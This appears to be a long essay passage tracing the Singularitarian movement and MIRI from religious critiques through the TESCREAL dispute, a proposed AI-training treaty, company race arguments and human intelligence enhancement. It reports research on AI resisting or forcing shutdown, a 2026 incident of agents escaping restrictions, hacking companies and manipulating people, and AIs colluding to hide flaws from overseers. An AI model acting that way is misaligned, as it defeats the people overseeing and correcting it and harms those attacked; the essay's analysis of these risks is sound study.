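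Geraci thought the religious content of the predictions mattered whether or not they were accurate, because it affected which machines people would fund and welcome. In his survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of these books. Kurzweil had spoken to the US Congress in support of nanotechnology funding, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate programme at his Singularity University. Geraci also argued that other cultures could imagine robots differently. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, which gave the machines a place in ordinary life without promising anyone an escape from the body.

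### What the texts of 2000 say

Yudkowsky expected this accusation. In the Principles, he defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He wrote that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. He also argued that a natural event happens because people make it happen, so a Singularity that was bound to come whatever anyone did would not count as natural. This distinguishes him from the authors Geraci studied. MacLeod's joke does not fit the definition either, because a rapture needs a chosen few, and the principle of Globalism excluded anyone who wanted a Singularity only for themselves.

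Still, the same documents are full of religious feeling. Under the heading "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, Yudkowsky held out the possibility of "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia", though he accepted that it might be unattainable. He wrote that he could accept the reality of child abuse, despair, old age, poverty and tyranny because he was working to stop all of it, permanently. He added that this could "never be a promise", but claimed the work freed him from the guilt that other people in rich countries feel. In the Plan, Yudkowsky hoped for a "Silicon Crusade" among technology millionaires. He wanted writers to make readers feel "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate".

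He also thought that people who imagine the most intelligent being they can will start to reshape themselves in its image, which is close to what many religions ask of believers. He admitted that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He said he would keep his sense of humour and always put the judgement "That's stupid" ahead of the cause.

### What the resemblance can show

None of this settles whether people will build a superintelligence or what it would do. Any claim about an enormous change is likely to attract religious language, whether it is true or false. The atomic bomb worked, and Robert Oppenheimer still said that its first explosion had reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of true claims of this kind attract such language, and 90% of false ones do. Someone who had given a claim an even chance of being true should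 then lower that only to 47% after hearing the language.

The movement's resemblance to religion is a good reason to check how believers handle evidence. The sociologist James Hughes (2007) made this point in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* at the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute helped to organise. He agreed with his audience that human-level AI was likely and dangerous. He said that he had a utopian and an apocalyptic side himself and did not disparage either, but he thought such feelings produced a "millennialist cognitive bias". When he pressed Singularitarians, they admitted that the Singularity might be a catastrophe but still wanted to go full speed ahead, because they would make sure that the AI was Friendly.

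Hughes compared this with nuclear war. Worrying that one might happen is not apocalyptic, he said, but somebody who is certain it will has a psychological problem. In his view, people who worry sensibly work on arms control and diplomacy rather than expecting "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" to solve the world's problems.

Yudkowsky's record fits this diagnosis only in part. People who are protecting a faith do not usually give up its main promise, but by 2004 he had abandoned his belief that a superintelligence would be good by nature. Hughes's description therefore fits the Yudkowsky of 2000 better than the one of 2007. But Yudkowsky had been very confident of his dates for nanotechnology without knowing what stages it would go through. He also still believed that a single event would decide everything and that a few people's work would decide how it went. He had changed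 only his view of what would happen if they did nothing. Comparing this belief to the Book of Revelation can't show whether it is true, because that depends on how suddenly AI would become powerful.

### A few people deciding for everyone

Hughes's joke about the three men in the laboratory was also a political objection, and others had raised similar ones before him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in his essay "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000), attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people are best understood as computers and that real computers will soon overtake them. He doubted this would happen, because software was not improving the way hardware was. He was more worried that the very rich would buy the benefits of new technology and leave everyone else behind. Ten years later he complained, in a line Geraci quotes, that Singularity books were as common in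 computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

In *Open the Future*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2004) blamed both enthusiasts, who said the Singularity was inevitable, and opponents, who wanted a small elite to control the technology, for leaving the public with nothing to decide. He did not name the institute. Like Yudkowsky, he thought bans would drive the work into secret laboratories, and he had said so in a debate with Bill Joy in April 2000. But he concluded that the knowledge should be open to everyone. If a terrorist misused biotechnology, he argued, many informed people would find a defence faster than a bureaucracy could. For example, stations monitoring the air for germs could send their data to millions of home computers instead of a few overloaded supercomputers.

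Openness helps most when people can deploy a defence about as fast as others can attack. Even when a germ is found quickly, a vaccine still takes months to make. Cascio also treated two kinds of openness as one. Publishing how a technology works lets people look for its flaws, but it does not give them a vote on whether anyone should build it, which he seemed to want when he wrote "let us all decide". The Plan did quite well on the first kind. It proposed open-source code and an institute that published its accounts, including salaries, although Yudkowsky gave up the open-source strategy within the year.

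*The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Bill Hibbard's annotated list of his writings on AI, calls for public authority over AI as well as public information about it. In 2005 he wrote that humanity must "exercise collective, democratic control over this technology", and in 2006 he complained that the Singularity Summit should have included somebody who wanted to regulate AI without banning it. He thought that researchers would benefit too. In 2008 he applied to AI the geneticist Craig Venter's argument that the troubles of genetically modified crops were partly due to too little openness and regulation. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had expected any regulation to spread until it stifled everything. Hibbard also wrote critiques of the institute's theories of Friendly AI, but in 2012 it gave him a prize for a safety paper and made him a research associate.

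Hughes had the most practical proposals. He wanted governments and security companies to watch for dangerous AI as they watch for computer viruses. His example was the Storm worm, which had infected up to two million machines that year and attacked researchers who tried to examine it. He pointed out that about forty countries already restricted exports of some software and supercomputers under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, so there were officials to talk to. One difficulty, he acknowledged, was that the police would probably need powerful AI of their own.

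The Plan shows that these critics had reason to worry. Yudkowsky wrote that if the movement could reach the Singularity without it becoming a matter of public policy, "I think maybe we should." He advised supporters to leave the most shocking ideas out of introductory articles and put them on web pages that interested readers would find later. He forbade lying and didn't want readers who went on to learn the whole story to feel deceived. But he wanted them to respond to the hopes before they read about the risks.

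He kept politics out because he considered the deepest questions about the Singularity "engineering questions". He did not want a board, a government or even a "planetary plebiscite" to settle them. When he asked who should decide how to program the final AI, he answered, "Well, me, of course," and then, more seriously, whoever knew most about it. His worst fear was that the institute's board would lose its nerve at the last moment, so he wanted the engineers to be free to walk out with the code. He distrusted power in anyone's hands, including his own, but he argued that if a committee could choose the AI's goals, nobody could explain why the government and every television commentator should not have a say too.

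This is a fair warning about meddling, but it does not make the decision technical. An engineer can tell a town how likely a dam is to burst, but the town should decide whether to live below it, and expertise gives the engineer no extra right to make that choice.

The movement's defence was in its Principles, which included Globalism and Solidarity. Solidarity treated the Singularity as belonging to all of humanity, so that anyone could help. Together, the two principles rule out a private paradise and give the builders, who would share everyone else's fate, a strong reason to be careful. But they give no one else a say in whether to take the risk. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal went further by giving everyone's extrapolated wishes equal weight, but it included no vote on whether to switch the machine on.

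His better defence was the supposed emergency. If a nanowar was about to kill everybody, there was no time to ask permission, and the people who started the war would not ask either. This argument had some force in 2000, but only as long as the deadline was believable.

### The TESCREAL dispute

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (a movement to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism (the community around the website LessWrong), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, share many founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics,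 which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They place both people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it in this tradition. They say that believers use the threat of extinction and the promise of utopia to justify building AI that has no defined purpose and is therefore unsafe, while neglecting people whom biased algorithms already harm.

The overlap was real, at least at the start, when More, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all wrote for the Extropians' mailing list. The movement also has a eugenicist ancestor in the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

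The evidence against Singularitarianism in particular is weaker. Eugenicists wanted some people to have descendants and others not to, while the Singularitarian principle of Globalism required the same future for everyone. Yudkowsky explained in the Principles that he included Globalism in the definition because people who wanted a Singularity for a chosen few might otherwise take over the name, and outsiders would then be right to call Singularitarians Nazis. But he also called intelligence "the essence of morality", so it is reasonable to ask how the movement would treat people it thought less intelligent.

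Proving that the movement descends from eugenics would not show that its claims about AI are false. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists, and scientists still use the statistical methods they invented. The movement's origins may help to explain which people it tends to overlook, but critics would have to show that it does overlook them.

Gebru and Torres had been using the term "TESCREAL" since 2023, so replies began before their paper came out. In June 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumped together philosophies with mutually exclusive principles. Hughes had been one of the Singularitarians' sharper critics, so their reply was not simply the movement defending itself. In 2024 Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Torres treated the groups as a single body and took philosophers'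 thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist.

The two sides still disagreed in May 2026, when Religion News Service asked whether a secular religion was driving the AI race. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said that it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Lazar's point about history is more important, because companies want profits and governments want military advantage, and either motive could produce a race to build powerful AI without the Extropians' influence. To show that the ideology made a difference, its critics would have to identify particular decisions that people would not have made without it.

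## From speeding up AI to calling for a halt, 2005–2026

In 2005 the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. Few scientists thought Friendly AI was worth studying, so the institute looked for people who might. It says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on how to reason, and the website LessWrong developed around them.

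### The Summits and DeepMind

The institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit, a conference it first held at Stanford University in 2006 with money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The San Francisco Chronicle called the event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to found the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Summit and hoped to meet Thiel there. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess instead of business. Thiel invited the two men back to present their company, and his fund became an early investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

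Legg shared the institute's fears. In 2011 he told LessWrong that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century", but he went on building it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have exaggerated Yudkowsky's influence, because Google and others would have put money into AI anyway. But the institute does seem to have helped speed up AI, which was its aim in 2000, after it had given up that aim.

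In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web address and the Summit to Singularity University. The next month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky complained that the word "Singularity" had by then picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations".

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend giving money to the institute. He complained that it had few accomplishments and little expert support, and he disagreed with its theory.

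Karnofsky thought an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because any mistake in the goal could be fatal. He preferred a "tool" to an "agent". Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. A very intelligent tool could likewise give advice and leave people to act on it. He also thought the institute's forecast required too many separate claims to be true at once. Five independent claims that are each 70% likely have only a 17% chance of all being true.

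Yudkowsky replied that an AI giving good advice on a hard problem still has to search through plans and predict their effects. If the best plan is too complicated for people to check, they may carry it out themselves and die as a result. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, accepted many of the complaints about its management and said it was already improving.

Both men were partly right about tools. AlphaFold is very useful even though it doesn't pursue any plans in the world. But customers also want the work done for them, and by 2025 companies were selling agents that could write and run software for hours.

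In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind and now considered the risks of advanced AI very important. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, began funding MIRI that year and awarded it $7.7 million in 2020. However, he didn't adopt MIRI's strategy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined its board, and in 2025 he went to work for Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees.

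### Why MIRI gave up on building a safe AI

The institute's hopes for Friendly AI rested on people being able to read the AI's program. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI's introduction to the subject from around 2010, argued that computer chips execute code almost perfectly predictably. It said that nobody could prove an AI would succeed in the world, but that researchers might be able to prove what it was trying to do, even after it had rewritten itself a million times.

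From 2013 MIRI worked on the mathematics this would require. One problem was how to make an AI accept being switched off. According to Burden et al., Nate Soares, later MIRI's president, and his colleagues found that an AI will resist being switched off if it values that less than its other options, and will try to make people press the off button if it values it more. If the designers balance the two values so that the AI is indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than very well. The work was useful, but it mostly showed how hard the problem was.

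MIRI started a second research programme in 2017 that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares announced that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Meanwhile, other researchers were making fast progress with neural networks. A neural network contains millions or billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the network's answers score well. Programmers write the training program, but they do not write the network's goals and cannot simply read them off the numbers. Researchers therefore could not prove what goals the systems that companies were building had. The computing power used to train leading systems was also growing quickly. According to figures in Burden et al., it doubled about every two years until 2010, every 5.7 months until about 2015, and roughly every ten months after that.

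In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that its main work would now be policy and public communication. MIRI made the change partly because it thought researchers were very unlikely to learn to align superhuman AI in time to prevent extinction. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI was also encouraged by the response to arguments like Yudkowsky's, who had called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Politicians and the public had taken such arguments more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other known plan was even less likely to.

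A MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed in a footnote, arguing that the institute should keep research at the centre of its work because regulators and company leaders needed technical arguments more than philosophical ones. A reader, objecting on different grounds, counted only ten or twenty people who had ever attacked the alignment problem with original ideas, many of whom started from similar assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. The failure of one small group is indeed weak evidence that a problem is insoluble, but it is better evidence that nobody should count on a solution by a particular date, which is all MIRI needs to show to justify a halt.

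### The book and the year after it

By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended research on the most capable AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

They argue that training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and that its goals may turn out quite different from those its makers intended. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, yet people now buy calorie-free sweeteners. A weak AI with odd goals may behave well because it has few other options, but a superhuman one could use the Earth's resources for its own purposes, and people would not get a second try. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the conclusion depend on "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods",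 so neither text claims that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the critics with the most obvious stake in the argument, run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) replies to people who had told them their work would destroy the world. The charge of unfalsifiability is serious. If good behaviour in today's AI counts for nothing because a stronger AI might behave differently, it is hard to say what evidence could change the minds of those who predict doom before it was too late. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison for AI training, since no one was watching early humans and correcting their tastes.

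Bad behaviour in today's AI should count as some evidence, though, and there was a good deal of it in 2026. In an anniversary post under the book's title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, models manipulated people online. These events show that companies could not reliably keep their agents within instructions, but not that a stronger AI would want to kill anyone, since the agents were largely trying to cheat on the tasks people had given them. Still, this behaviour is close to the failure Yudkowsky described in 2001, in which an AI does terrible things to finish an ordinary job.

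MIRI said in a statement that autumn, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, that it had been warning about the threat of extinction "for over two decades". This is right if the count starts in about 2003. MIRI (2025) was less accurate in a fundraising appeal, where it described its main focus from 2000 onwards as research on building superhuman AI without catastrophe. Bourgon had written in 2024 that the founders first wanted to build it as quickly as possible.

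### The proposed halt

MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would begin as an agreement between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the treaty's fifteen articles.

The treaty's main rules would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. A training run of more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and one of more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. For further training of an existing model, the maximum would be 10²³. By 2025 companies had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations, beginning with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The treaty would ban any new training run of that size.

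The treaty would control chips because inspectors cannot see software from outside a building. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

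A rough calculation shows why the permitted cluster size is only sixteen H100s. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, a hidden cluster of sixteen could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about eighteen days, but would need about five years to reach the illegal level of 10²⁴.

This works only while training methods stay the same. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do after about two years what once took 10²⁵. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis. It would let countries demand inspections at short notice and would protect whistleblowers. If sanctions and other measures failed, countries could use cyberattacks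 or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. MIRI expects countries to reach such an agreement in stages, starting with advance notice of large training runs and promises not to attack each other's infrastructure.

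The council that judges violations would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only when both agreed, so it could hardly rule against either. If one cheated, the other would have to resort to sanctions, withdrawal or force, and using force against a nuclear power carries its own risk of catastrophe.

### What changed since Nonsuppression

In 2000 the Principles forbade Singularitarians to use coercion to hold back any technology. Under the treaty, governments would use coercion to hold back AI, including bombing if necessary. Around 2010 the institute was still closer to the Principles. It mentioned Bill Joy's call for restrictions but replied that the benefits of AI and the competition for them would make a global treaty "very difficult to enforce".

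Yudkowsky's most important change of mind is about how much it matters who builds superintelligence first. He used to argue that a ban would leave the work to worse people, which matters if the outcome depends on the builders' character. He now thinks that nobody could control the result with present methods, so it makes little difference who gets there first, and stopping the careful developers loses nothing as long as the careless ones stop too. Nanotechnology has also stopped being a reason to hurry. If a rushed AI has a 2% chance of turning out well and a delayed one 30%, rushing passes the test given earlier only when other dangers have more than a 93% chance of destroying civilisation during the delay.

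A halt also looks easier to enforce than it did in 1999, when Yudkowsky thought a group could secretly build an AI on ordinary home computers. Leading systems now require enormous numbers of specialised chips from a few factories, which makes them easier to find than he expected, though better training methods could eventually make home computers sufficient.

In 2000 he had also predicted that regulation would spread from one technology to the next, and gave this as a reason to oppose the first law. The draft treaty fits his prediction, since it starts with training runs and extends to chip factories and published research. MIRI now accepts the wider controls because it thinks narrower ones would fail.

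MIRI still holds two of the old beliefs, that the creation of superintelligence will decide nearly everything and that humanity should eventually build it. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this would produce.

### The companies' version of the argument

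The Singularitarians of 2000 wanted to build AI first because they believed someone else would soon build something worse. Leading AI companies now make a similar argument about their rivals' AI.

Anthropic described its strategy as "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company argued, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the field to others. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue, and if the democracies stopped, autocracies would continue. He wanted to deny China advanced chips so that democracies would have time to be careful.

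The argument has helped to create the race it describes. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI was founded that December. In 2021 some of its staff left to found Anthropic, with a stronger emphasis on safety. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but together they increased the number of leading companies from one to three.

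Competition can also lead a company to weaken its own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous abilities, but allows it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

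The companies also expect AI to help make later AI safe, which is the leverage argument again. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 relies partly on "amplified oversight". For example, a person who cannot alone check a long computer program written by an AI might ask a second AI to look for mistakes, and then judge only the mistakes it points out. This could work well if flaws are hard to find but easy to recognise. It fails if both AIs miss the same flaw or cooperate to hide it.

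Timing is also a problem. Suppose safety needs ten years of human research and dangerous AI needs only five. If AI speeds up both kinds of work equally, the dangerous AI still comes first. AI would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as the other work, and a company can influence this by how it divides its computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team that would build an automated alignment researcher within four years. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

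The companies also hope to use their lead to defend people against misuse. After discovering that its Mythos model was extremely good at hacking, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the project as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. A careful developer that is first to develop a dangerous ability can give defenders a head start, though this only helps if they fix their software in time. But Anthropic also created the ability it was defending against, and would have had less to defend against if nobody had built such models.

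### Bengio and the people who left

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that the resignation was unusual because important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that the companies' own chief executives were by then calling for a slowdown.

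Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". The companies answer that they are locked in a race.

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed AI company employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He described two beliefs that keep the race going. One is that China must not get self-improving AI before the United States does. The other, held by each American company, is that it must win because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejected both, arguing that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such AI safely. Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way when he stopped caring who won.

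Bengio admitted that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. If all the cautious employees left, less cautious ones might continue the work, which is the old argument against bans. He answered that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Whether leaving would help depends on how hard the cautious employees are to replace, and he gave no evidence on that.

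Bengio still saw AI as part of the solution. He wanted people to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Critics doubt that it can keep pace with AI companies. Bengio said it lacked time and people, so his plan, like MIRI's, depends on someone slowing the race.

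### Handing decisions to AI

If an aligned superintelligence can be built, people will have to choose how much authority to give it. Yudkowsky faced this question in 2001, when he imagined a Sysop with control over all matter in human space. In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies quarrelled publicly over the same question.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They think that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited remarks by Amodei, who suggested in 2024 that a future economy might have AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward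 in people. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

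Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. He also thought AI might have to stay under meaningful human supervision when it helps develop its successors. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address the earlier remarks.

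His main defence was that letting AI govern society is different from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction holds for driving, because people agree that crashes are bad and can count them, so they can tell whether the AI drives better and take the wheel back if it does not. But people do not agree on what a good distribution of wealth would be, and no measure comparable to a crash count could settle the question. His 2024 example therefore seems to count as governing by his own distinction, although he offered it only as one possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

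The distinction may also be hard to maintain once enough tasks are handed over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand the financial, political and scientific systems they depend on. In that case, nobody would have voted to hand anything over, and each task might have looked as harmless as driving.

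## Enhancing human intelligence instead

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of superhuman AI and use the extra time to make some people much more intelligent. Those people would then work out how to build AI safely. Vinge recommended intelligence amplification (IA) in 1993, but the Singularitarians of 2000 kept it mainly as a fallback.

### Why the movement chose AI

In 2000, Yudkowsky chose AI over human enhancement because he expected most kinds of enhancement to arrive after nanotechnology and thought funding could speed up AI more easily. The Plan let the institute fund projects that might lead to a Singularity in other ways, as long as more important work did not suffer. "But maybe we only think it's the critical path," Yudkowsky added about AI.

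Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons in his 2006 chapter on global risks. He argued that nobody designed the human brain to be improved. Its parts evolved to work together within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of its chemicals can bring on schizophrenia. Programmers can design an AI from the start to modify itself safely. He compared enhancing the brain to scaling up a bird, and thought it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch. He added that regulators might forbid experiments on people, and that even a genius needs years to learn a subject.

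He also thought that modest enhancement would achieve little. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 is much easier than making a Nobel Prize winner smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But many people already have an IQ of 140, so anyone who wants such a person to work on existential risk could simply find one.

His strategic argument was that neglecting Friendly AI could be fatal if people were counting on enhanced humans to solve the problem and AI came first. If they worked on Friendly AI and enhanced humans came first, they would have lost little. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans did come first, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a kind of enhancement that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

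He was right about the order. By 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, while no treatment could make a healthy adult much more intelligent. But his strategic argument assumed that work on Friendly AI would not hasten dangerous AI. If Altman was right about Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind and OpenAI, that assumption was false.

### The case for starting with people

Even in 2006, Yudkowsky granted that IA had a great advantage in that a kind person already has the complicated moral feelings that programmers would somehow have to give an AI. This mattered less while he still hoped to work out how to give an AI those feelings. It became the main argument for IA once MIRI no longer expected researchers to align superhuman AI in time.

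Enhanced people would also gain power slowly. They cannot copy themselves quickly, their skulls limit the size of their brains, and each generation takes about twenty years to grow up. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce expected that gains from changes to inherited genes would build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, although he thought people who edited their own genes would improve faster.

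Pearce, however, did not think human values were a safe starting point. Men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he considered unmodified human nature a bigger danger than a runaway AI. He therefore wanted to change people's feelings as well as their intelligence. His objection is a good argument against complacency about human values, but it does not much change the comparison with AI, because people have long experience of what humans want and how to restrain them, and very little such experience with superhuman machines.

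Interest in IA revived in 2023. In *We have to Upgrade*, the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued that there could be no good outcome for humanity unless people became superintelligent too. He described a race to upgrade people before they lose control of AI. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter put the chance of such an upgrade within about fifteen years at "essentially zero". A long enough halt to AI would answer this objection, which is why the two proposals are now made together.

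Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, surveyed the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (October 2024). He believed that safe AI depends on solving philosophical problems that people now alive cannot solve in the few decades available. He wanted many people whose ability was seven standard deviations, or 105 IQ points, above the average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. Since roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, there has probably never been one.

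Benson-Tilsen compared the methods in what he called a "table of made-up numbers", but he was confident about his favourite, changing or selecting the genes of future children. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to support such work. It held conferences on reproductive technology in Berkeley in June 2025 and June 2026.

### Choosing an embryo

The simplest genetic method already exists. Doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Clinics have long used this to avoid diseases that a single faulty gene can cause.

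Intelligence is harder to select for because thousands of genetic variants affect it, each very slightly. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate the effect of each variant. They then add up the effects of the variants an embryo carries to get a polygenic score, which predicts how the child's intelligence will compare with other people's.

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

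Gain = *E*(*n*) · *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos. *E*(*n*) is the average of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is 1.54.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the best-known early estimate in a 2014 paper, which Shulman had worked on as a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). They set *s* at 7.5 IQ points, so the best of ten embryos would be about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) above one picked at random. A blog post about their work, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), calls this the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

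The estimate depends on how good the polygenic score is. If the score explains a share *r*² of the differences in IQ among the whole population, then

*s* = 15 · √(*r*²/2)

The share is halved because the genetic variance between siblings is only about half that between strangers. A spread of 7.5 points therefore requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ across the population, and no score available in 2014 came close to that.

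Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score, which explained 4.3% of the differences. They paired 919 young Greek men at random as imaginary parents and simulated embryos from their DNA. The best of five embryos gained about 2.5 points, and the best of ten about 3. The formula gives nearly the same results, as the middle column of this table shows.

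| Embryos | Gain if *s* = 7.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | Gain if *s* = 2.2 (the 2019 score) | Gain if *s* = 4.5 (implied by a seller's figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 14.7 |

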